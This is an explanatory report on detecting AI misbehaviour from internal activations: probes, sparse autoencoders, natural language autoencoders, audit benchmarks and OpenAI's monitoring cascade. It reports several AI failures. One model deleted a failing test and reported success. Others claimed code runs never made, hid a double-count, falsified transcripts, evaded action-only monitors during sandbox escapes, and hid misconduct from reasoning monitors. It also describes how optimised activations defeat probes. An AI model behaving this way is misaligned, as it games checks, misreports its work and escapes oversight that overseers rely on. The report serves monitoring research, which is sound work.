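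Such a result is hard to interpret if the labels are wrong. In one Liars' Bench setting, models answer questions about dangerous science incorrectly under pressure. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies. Models trained to lie pose a different problem. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it as a reflex with no belief behind it, and in either case there is no lie to detect.

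Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One model assumes that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing it, and then does so. The researchers kept only the cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief.

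They compared several detectors on these models and on models that were only instructed to lie. The Apollo-style probe averages its scores over the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked afterwards whether it lied. The third detector uses no activations, only the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught (recall) and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so 0.5 is chance.

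| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers more often than not, but at its threshold its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance. If it flagged 1% of honest answers, it would have caught only about 5% of the lies. The researchers trained new probes for each model, so outdated probes can't explain the drop in performance.

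A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Also, nobody in the tests was trying to evade the detectors.

Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, though only for instructed lies, so size doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Researchers created the lies in both groups, so these results don't show how a probe would perform on a lie that arose in ordinary use. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies Apollo's method to Chinese models that withhold or falsify politically sensitive facts. This is closer to deployment because the models' developers, not the researchers, are responsible for that behaviour.

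### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so developers want to know when a model believes it is being tested. This also matters in deployment, because an agent that mistakes a real server for a simulation may be less careful with it.

Most of the published figures come from written reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarises an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they might be in a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions examined in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one unexpected result, OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

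*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) showed that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The labels recorded where each prompt came from, not whether the model recognised it as a test, so a probe trained on them may respond to features such as a multiple-choice format. To measure awareness, researchers would need examples of the same kind of prompt in which the model does and does not recognise a test. The most readily available label is whether the model writes that it suspects a test, but a probe trained on that label might miss models that recognise a test without writing so.

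### Sparse autoencoders

All of these probes need labelled examples of the failure. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Goodfire trained on Kimi K2 Thinking, needs none for its training. It learns its dictionary from ordinary activations and rewrites each activation h as follows:

f = ReLU(E · h + c)

ĥ = D · f + b

Loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The matrix E turns h into a much longer list f, and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero. Each nonzero entry is the strength of one "feature". The matrix D is the dictionary, which contains one direction per feature. The active directions are added together to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. The first part of the loss penalises a poor approximation, and the second strong or numerous features. An activation of 8,000 numbers might become a list of a million, of which 100 are not zero.

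After training, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a name, such as "secrecy". This labelling can reveal a feature that nobody had thought to look for.

The approximation leaves something out. Researchers measure the unexplained share as the squared error divided by the total variation of the activations:

Unexplained share = Σ |h − ĥ|² / Σ |h − h̄|²

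Here h̄ is the average activation. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had 34 million features, explained at least 65% of the variation in activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

An autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations can easily leave out a rare failure. Suppose activations vary around their average by a mean squared distance of 100, and a failure adds a shift with a squared length of 25 on one token in 100,000. Ignoring that shift adds 0.00025 to the average squared error, or 0.00025% of the total variation, so learning a direction for it barely improves the autoencoder's training performance. A probe doesn't have this problem, because its developers can fill half the training set with failures.

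In two comparisons from 2025, classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features offered little benefit over standard methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested such classifiers on 113 datasets, including cases with few labels, wrong labels, rare positives and distribution shift, and found no consistent gain from adding them to a set of standard methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of data, while classifiers that used a few autoencoder features generalised worse. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

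Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They argued that the comparisons used tasks that already had labels, where a probe should be expected to win, and that the value of a dictionary lies in suggesting what to label. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same year, contains an example. Researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during training and found several related to fake or suspicious scenarios. When they suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

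This is a good argument for using sparse autoencoders in investigations, but a weaker one for using them in continuous monitoring. Once researchers have found a worrying feature, they can collect examples and train a probe, and the 2025 results suggest the probe will often work better than the feature itself. Spanioli and David's 2026 system made it practical to check features on all traffic, but their speed tests don't show that the features reveal unforeseen failures. Cooney and colleagues (2026) list active features as possible evidence of a model's beliefs and note that sufficiently reliable and general evidence is hard to obtain.

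### Distance from normal activations

Anomaly detection dispenses with named features as well. The operator collects activations from ordinary traffic and flags new ones that lie far from them. The standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the normal activations, and the matrix Σ describes how their numbers vary, separately and together. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers that vary independently, the first typically by 10 and the second by 1. An activation that differs from the average by 10, only in the first number, has a distance of 1. One that differs by 5, only in the second, has a distance of 5 and is far more unusual.

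Lee and colleagues used this distance in 2018 to detect unfamiliar and manipulated inputs to image classifiers. The large number of dimensions in a language model's activations makes failures harder to detect this way. If activations of 8,000 numbers followed a normal distribution, d² would average 8,000 for harmless traffic and typically vary by about 126. A failure that shifted the activation by five standard deviations in one direction would add only 25 to d², too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A probe for that direction would measure the full shift. To catch half of such failures at a false positive rate of 1%, the distance-based detector would need a shift of about 17 standard deviations. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and operators can reduce the number of dimensions first, but a detector that covers every direction is always less sensitive to any particular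 one than a probe for that direction.

Unusual activations are also mostly harmless. A poem in Welsh, a damaged file or the first questions about a new product can all produce activations far from those in last month's traffic. Anomaly detection can help with new, rare failures, but it misses common ones, which is worse for safety than raising false alarms. If a model regularly flatters users or invents references, those failures are part of the normal data, so their activations lie close to it.

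Attackers can also aim for activations that look ordinary. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues optimised attacks against anomaly detectors, probes and sparse autoencoders in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), and found all of them vulnerable. Against probes for harmfulness, the attacks often cut recall from 100% to zero while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. The attackers could compute gradients through the model and the monitor, which users of a closed service can't do.

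### Why a monitor misses a failure

Sometimes the activations contain no trace of the failure. An agent that deletes the only backup on a server may believe that a second copy exists because someone wrote so in a file. Its internal states will then resemble those of an agent doing routine cleaning, since they don't contain the fact that no other copy exists. Similarly, a model that repeats a false claim it learned from thousands of websites may process the claim just as it processes a true one. Better methods of reading activations can't detect these failures, so the operator needs outside information, such as a check of the actual backups.

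In other cases the trace exists at a layer or token that the monitor doesn't read, as when a probe reads only the prompt and the model invents a citation in its answer. Reading more layers and tokens solves this problem.

The reader may also receive the relevant activation but fail to recognise it because its training included nothing similar. The operator then needs new training examples. The failures in Duan's experiments on updated models were mostly of this kind, since new probes trained on the same sites recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

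These causes can be hard to tell apart. Cooney and colleagues used instructions alone, without fine-tuning, to have an ordinary model hide its assumption about the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe performed at chance (0.50 balanced accuracy), while the Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85. The information was therefore present in the model's internal states, at least after a follow-up question. But the probes differed in both training examples and reading position, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the gap.

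An operator can test the possible reasons for a missed failure in turn, but only with labelled cases of it. If a new probe at the same site detects the failure, the old probe hadn't learned to detect it. If only a probe at another site works, the monitor was reading the wrong site. If no probe works, the internal states may contain no trace of the failure, though a more powerful probe might still find one.

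### Plans spread over passes, files and agents

Some failures are spread across several sessions or agents, so no single activation represents the whole failure. For example, an agent might write part of a program, save a note in a file and lose the rest of its context. A new session then reads the note and adds another part. Each session processes only its own text, so its activations may not represent the finished program. Several agents can divide a plan in the same way by exchanging messages.

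Combining scores helps only if each agent's score carries some evidence. Suppose 100 agents work on one plan and each raises its probe's score by half a standard deviation, too little to trigger an alarm. If the scores are otherwise independent, their sum rises by five of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. But the operator must know which agents are working together. If the harm comes only from the combination of their work, the individual scores don't rise, so adding them doesn't help. A monitor then has to read the files and messages that connect the agents.

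The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved many agents that shared a message board. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the board, and that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by METR, an independent evaluator, mentions activations. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry argues that internal readings would have been valuable because agents can't edit them as they can edit a transcript. That is plausible for the individual agents, but investigators would still have needed the messages to reconstruct what the group was doing. Henry acknowledges that the available tools are immature, quoting Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most techniques struggle with long reasoning and agents in complex environments.

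### Whether internal readers can replace written reasoning

Any capable language model can read a plan stated in written reasoning, even a plan nobody anticipated. No probe covers as wide a range of concepts, though activation verbalizers, which describe activations in words, are meant to. If written reasoning became less informative, tools that read internal states would have to cover a much wider range of failures than they do now.

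AISI has found signs of that. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

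凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

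Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning. According to the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, so a monitor that relies on it would have nothing to read.

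Letting a monitor read more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, though AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

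Despite these weaknesses, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The results on deception support that judgement, because the probes lost most of their accuracy on lies that models had been trained to tell, which a reader of the reasoning could still detect. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, other things being equal, developers choose designs that require models to write out long reasoning, until methods for reading internal states provide similar insight.

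## Detailed readings of a sample of cases

Because an activation verbalizer describes activations in words, it can mention something that nobody thought to train a probe for. But it needs so much computation that an operator can use it only on a sample of cases. The value of these readings depends on how accurate the descriptions are and which cases the operator chooses.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

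In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to turn Claude's activations into text and back. They call each pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

The first model, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, and the software inserts the activation in place of one token's vector. The verbalizer then describes the activation in a few short paragraphs. The second model, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It has to reproduce the original activation from the description alone.

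At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained both models on these pairs of activations and lists before the main training.

In the main training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation h, and the reconstructor turns each description into an estimate ĥ. The software scales both vectors to length 1. Slightly simplified, the reward for a description is:

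Reward = −|h − ĥ|² = −2(1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the original and the estimate. A description that leads to an estimate 25° off gets a reward of −0.19, while one that leads to an estimate 45° off gets −0.59, so reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. The reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the same descriptions.

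Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction explains. That share was 30–40% after the first stage and 60–80% after the main training. As with sparse autoencoders, the 20–40% that the descriptions still miss could include a rare failure.

The reward does not require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Each change reduced fidelity only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. But in some early runs without the first training stage, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

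### Invented details and what the descriptions add

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were correct about 64% of the time, but specific quotes and numbers only 24%. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training may not solve the problem.

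Anthropic's researchers look for themes instead of relying on single statements, and they give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims were more often true in their tests. But checking for recurrence requires several readings when one might otherwise be enough.

Claims about what the model believes are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself, so the researchers look for independent evidence. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote any, often before the prompt contained a plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

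Critics object that accurate reconstruction does not prove that a description explains what an activation does, because a description can contain enough clues to distinguish one activation from others without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Ordinary linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. Another reason for caution is that the first training stage teaches the verbalizer to imitate another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking.

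Other experiments suggest that the descriptions do more than paraphrase the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight activations than when given the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used copies of a model fine-tuned to hint at different secret words. The verbalizer produced different descriptions for three copies given the same text, which it could not have done if it were only rewriting the text.

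This evidence justifies following up on a description, but not treating a single description as proof of what a model believes.

### Recognition of tests in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used an early version of the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The system card from February 2026 lists it as "activation oracles" among the practical tools the company tried. One aim was to find out how often the model recognised that it was being tested but did not write this.

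Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each. A transcript counted as "aware" if a grading model judged that at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

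By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Written suspicion exceeded 5% only in an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, but less than 1% on real conversations from claude.ai.

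The 5% mark comes from a comparison using 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The method flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. A result of 26% is clearly higher than the true rate, but a result just above 5% may not be.

The method also misses cases. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected awareness of being tested less often than that awareness appeared openly in the model's responses, apparently because it examined only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. Even tokens right next to the written suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention a test.

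The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure changed when it should. Pushing the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they rewrote, although some differences were within the noise. The measure is therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

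### The share of a service's tokens that a verbalizer could read

Each description is about 500 tokens long, and the verbalizer has the same architecture as the model it describes, so describing one activation takes about as much computation as generating 500 tokens of an ordinary answer. For Gemma 3 27B, that is about 27 trillion operations, roughly 40 million times as many as a probe on all layers uses for the same token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe the activation at every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A transcript of that length would require about 5 million tokens of descriptions.

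The table shows what a hypothetical service could read if it devoted additional computation to a verbalizer. The service processes a trillion tokens a day in 2 billion exchanges of 500 tokens each, and the verbalizer produces 50 readings per selected exchange, as in the Opus 4.6 test.

| Additional computation | Tokens read per day | Share of tokens | Share of exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 million | 0.002% | 0.02% |
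| 10% | 200 million | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 2 billion | 0.2% | 2% |

The first row roughly matches the compute budget of Anthropic's weapons cascade. With that budget, the verbalizer could read one token in 50,000. Reading every token would take 500 times as much computation as the service itself.

The real shares would probably be lower. The estimate assumes that all tokens take the same hardware time, but generated tokens take more than prompt tokens, and a verbalizer's output consists entirely of generated tokens. Another model also has to read the descriptions. But a smaller verbalizer or shorter descriptions would reduce the hardware time needed.

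An operator can cover more exchanges by reading fewer tokens in each. With one reading per exchange, the 1% budget would cover 1% of exchanges. Similarly, in part of its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic read only the colon after the word "Assistant" at the start of each turn, because the model often stores information about its upcoming response there. Such a reading can't detect anything that first arises later in the turn.

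The operator can also use a probe to select the cases. If the probe selected the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, the same budget would allow ten readings in each. As in any cascade, the second stage can't catch what the probe misses, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen exchanges.

### What audits before release examine

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 describe several ways of choosing transcripts for a closer look at the model's internals.

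| Model and purpose | Transcripts | How Anthropic chose them | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, review of training | Training episodes | Regular samples, then those with unusually strong sparse-autoencoder features | None |
| Mythos Preview, recognition of tests | Simulated conversations from behavioural audits | Excluded scenarios that mention testing | None |
| Mythos Preview, comparison | Internal Claude Code sessions | Real internal use | 465 |
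| Opus 5, unspoken reasoning | Mostly from an early version | Flagged by behavioural monitors | None |
| Mythos 5.1, unspoken reasoning | Mostly from an early version | Flagged by behavioural monitors | None |

To review Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and found sparse-autoencoder features that matched them. It then sampled training transcripts at intervals and flagged those in which a feature reached the top 1% of its usual range. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with an innocent explanation, such as a fictional character who deceives someone. Staff read the most worrying groups.

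One transcript in the system card shows how a verbalizer can add to what sparse autoencoder features reveal. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions after the deletion included "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'", and about 10% of the tokens had descriptions that referred to grading. A sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. It suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to contain one.

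Anthropic measured recognition of tests by counting single turns instead of whole transcripts. In the simulated conversations, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being tested, which was mostly unwritten, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In the Claude Code sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed unwritten awareness. These rates aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.6, which count a transcript as aware if any of 50 tokens shows awareness.

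For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave the NLA to a Claude-based investigator, which looked for places where the NLA's descriptions conflicted with the model's visible reasoning or went beyond it. In one case, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules counted the same receipt twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would note the overlap, while the NLA's descriptions of the same tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the task had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

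Using the same process on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found a session in which the model could not run code but told the user that one strategy won "in my runs". The descriptions at those tokens included "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic also found cases in which the model appeared to recognise a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment.

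For its audits of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic chose transcripts that its behavioural monitors had already flagged. Reading them can help explain known misbehaviour, but measuring how often a model behaves well while its internal states suggest something worse would require a random sample of unflagged transcripts. The activations also came from early versions of the models, so the released models may differ.

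### AuditBench and the value of internal tools

To test whether internal tools help an auditor, researchers need models whose hidden problems they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

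The researchers produced four versions of the model for each behaviour. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a simpler method that shows it good responses or a stronger one, KTO, that also penalises its earlier confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that the model had a hidden behaviour. It could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had another tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 audits.

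| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the answer, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent, Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

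In the best set-up, a second model writes the openings of many texts, and the model under audit continues them without the usual chat format. This can reveal training material that the audited model conceals in conversation. Without the second model's prompts, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained to answer questions about an activation. On models trained with documents and the simpler method of discouraging confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and the same method. On models trained more strongly against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

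Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. In one case, a model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for this kind of cheating. A more capable investigator might use the same evidence better.

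The comparison also doesn't settle whether an NLA would help, since Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test one. The best tools had a second model that generated varied prompts, while the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. Every model in the benchmark also shows its hidden behaviour in some of its outputs, which favours tools that elicit outputs. A tool that reads a model's internals should have its greatest advantage when an auditor can't find a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

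Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a different task. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, the system that grades answers during training. Auditors had to discover this motive, not just the odd habits it produced, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

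However, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditors found. Together with AuditBench, this suggests that auditors should find misbehaviour by prompting the model in many ways, then use internal readings to investigate why it occurs. The results also depend on the layer, since an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model produced no descriptions that mentioned the reward model.

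AuditBench's most important result for a release decision may be how often the audits failed. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, even though the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. So an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, whether or not the auditor read the model's internals.

### Turning a finding into a standing probe

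Reading a few cases can suggest what a cheaper monitor should look for in all traffic. For example, after reading the session in which Mythos 5.1 reported results from a program it had never run, an operator might want to build a probe for such reports. The operator would first need many more examples. Sessions in which the model claimed to have run code but had no way to run it would provide clear cases of false reports. Sessions in which it ran the code and reported the result correctly would provide the contrast.

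If trained on only these two groups, the probe might just learn to recognise whether the model had access to tools. The operator would therefore add sessions in which the model had tools but didn't use them before claiming a result, and sessions without tools in which the user supplied a real result. After training the probe on the model's activations at the claims, the operator could set its threshold using ordinary traffic and run it in a shadow deployment.

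In this example, the verbalizer supplies only the idea for the probe. The labels come from records of what the model ran, so details the verbalizer invents can't corrupt them. No such record exists for a property such as whether the model recognises a test. The operator could use graded descriptions as labels, but the probe would then learn their errors. Generating 20,000 descriptions would take little compute, about 10 million tokens, or 0.001% of a day's traffic at the service above.

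The nearest published case comes from the training of Mythos Preview. While investigating individual transcripts, Anthropic noticed some striking sparse-autoencoder features and added them to the list it checked in later samples, so findings from single cases became part of a regular monitor. The monitor covered samples of training transcripts, not live traffic, and used existing features instead of newly trained probes.

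Anthropic also built a probe to detect when a model recognizes a test, using pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without saying that it was a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores agreed only weakly with the judgements based on the verbalizer's descriptions. Without independent labels, there is no way to tell which of the two was wrong. Prompts that announce a test may also differ from situations in which a model infers that it is being tested, so the operator would need to check the probe on the latter before relying on it for all traffic.

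Both kinds of reader also need maintenance when the model changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little fidelity on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained for. A larger update may require training a new NLA, and for Gemma 3 27B the main training stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs. Retraining a probe takes far less computation, provided the operator has kept the labelled examples.

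## What is and is not monitored in deployed systems

By late 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all using probes. Anthropic's and Google's probes screen for misuse by users, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI also uses probes to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, largely in the company's own research and engineering work. OpenAI publicly described that system on October 29, 2026, about three and a half months after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face.

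### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI monitors traffic with a cascade in which activation probes screen the traffic, a language model reviews the cases they flag, and an agent investigates those the model finds suspicious. In sensitive workloads, an automated investigation then checks the case against other records before the system alerts a person.

The reviewer reads the monitored agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. Diario TI reports that the reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted. The investigating agent can also read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to test what happened. OpenAI runs two versions of the investigator. The security version looks for incidents that call for intervention, such as an escape from a test environment, and the alignment version looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study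 even if it poses no immediate danger.

The final check draws on network logs, system telemetry and information from earlier incidents. This evidence matters because agents can falsify their transcripts, and METR found that some did so in July. An agent that omits a connection from its transcript may still leave a trace of it in the network log.

Only the probes read internal states. All the later layers work from text, actions and system records.

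### Workloads that skip the probes

In most workloads, the reviewer reads what the probes flag and a random 5% of what they pass. The reviewer reads the random sample because, according to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In two important workloads, the reviewer reads all the traffic, and the probes aren't used. These are frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models by rewarding success at tasks, and OpenAI employees' use of Codex.

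NDTV Profit attributes this exception to the sensitivity of the probes. That would make sense if the probes flagged most of this traffic, since screening would then save little computation. OpenAI may also consider a miss in these workloads too serious to risk, because cases with low probe scores usually don't reach any later layer.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a probe's misses can matter. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agent sessions contain a failure. The probe flags 90% of familiar failures, only 20% of failures of a new kind, and 10% of harmless sessions. The reviewer recognises 80% of the failures it reads.

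| Arrangement | Sessions the reviewer reads | Failures found if all are familiar | Failures found if all are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe first, plus 5% of what it passes | About 14,500 | 72 | 19 |
| Reviewer reads everything | 100,000 | 80 | 80 |

The probe cuts the reviewer's work to about a seventh. With familiar failures, using the probe means missing eight cases out of 80. When the failures are of a new kind, the cascade misses about three-quarters of those the reviewer would have found. The exception therefore suggests that OpenAI trusts its probes to save computation where it can accept some misses, but doesn't yet trust them to choose what the reviewer reads in these two workloads.

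Without the probes, a failure that leaves no sign in the reasoning, actions or logs can't trigger an alarm in frontier training or internal Codex use, unless something else there reads activations. This matters more as models such as GPT-6 Astra get better at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI could run the probes on this traffic and give the scores to the reviewer as extra evidence, much as Anthropic combines its probe's score with its classifier's.

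Monitoring a training run also creates a risk that doesn't arise in ordinary use. If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up. OpenAI says it has observed this effect, so when a training sample triggers a monitor, it leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. The monitors run asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for their results.

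OpenAI does use the flags to track how behaviour changes during training and to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. These decisions could still favour models that raise fewer flags. But OpenAI makes far fewer such decisions than reward updates, so they should put much less pressure on a model to hide its misconduct.

### Workloads, hours and delays

According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and environments in which a model runs with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes monitoring across "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools.

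An unknown amount of work falls outside the system, because only "most" of it is covered. In these statements, a workload counts as monitored if any layer covers it. Internal Codex use is fully covered in this sense, although its traffic skips the only layer that reads activations.

The hours at which an alert can page someone, meaning call a member of staff to respond at once, also differ between workloads.

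| Workload | Activation probes | What the reviewer reads | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Skipped | All of it, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work | At any hour |
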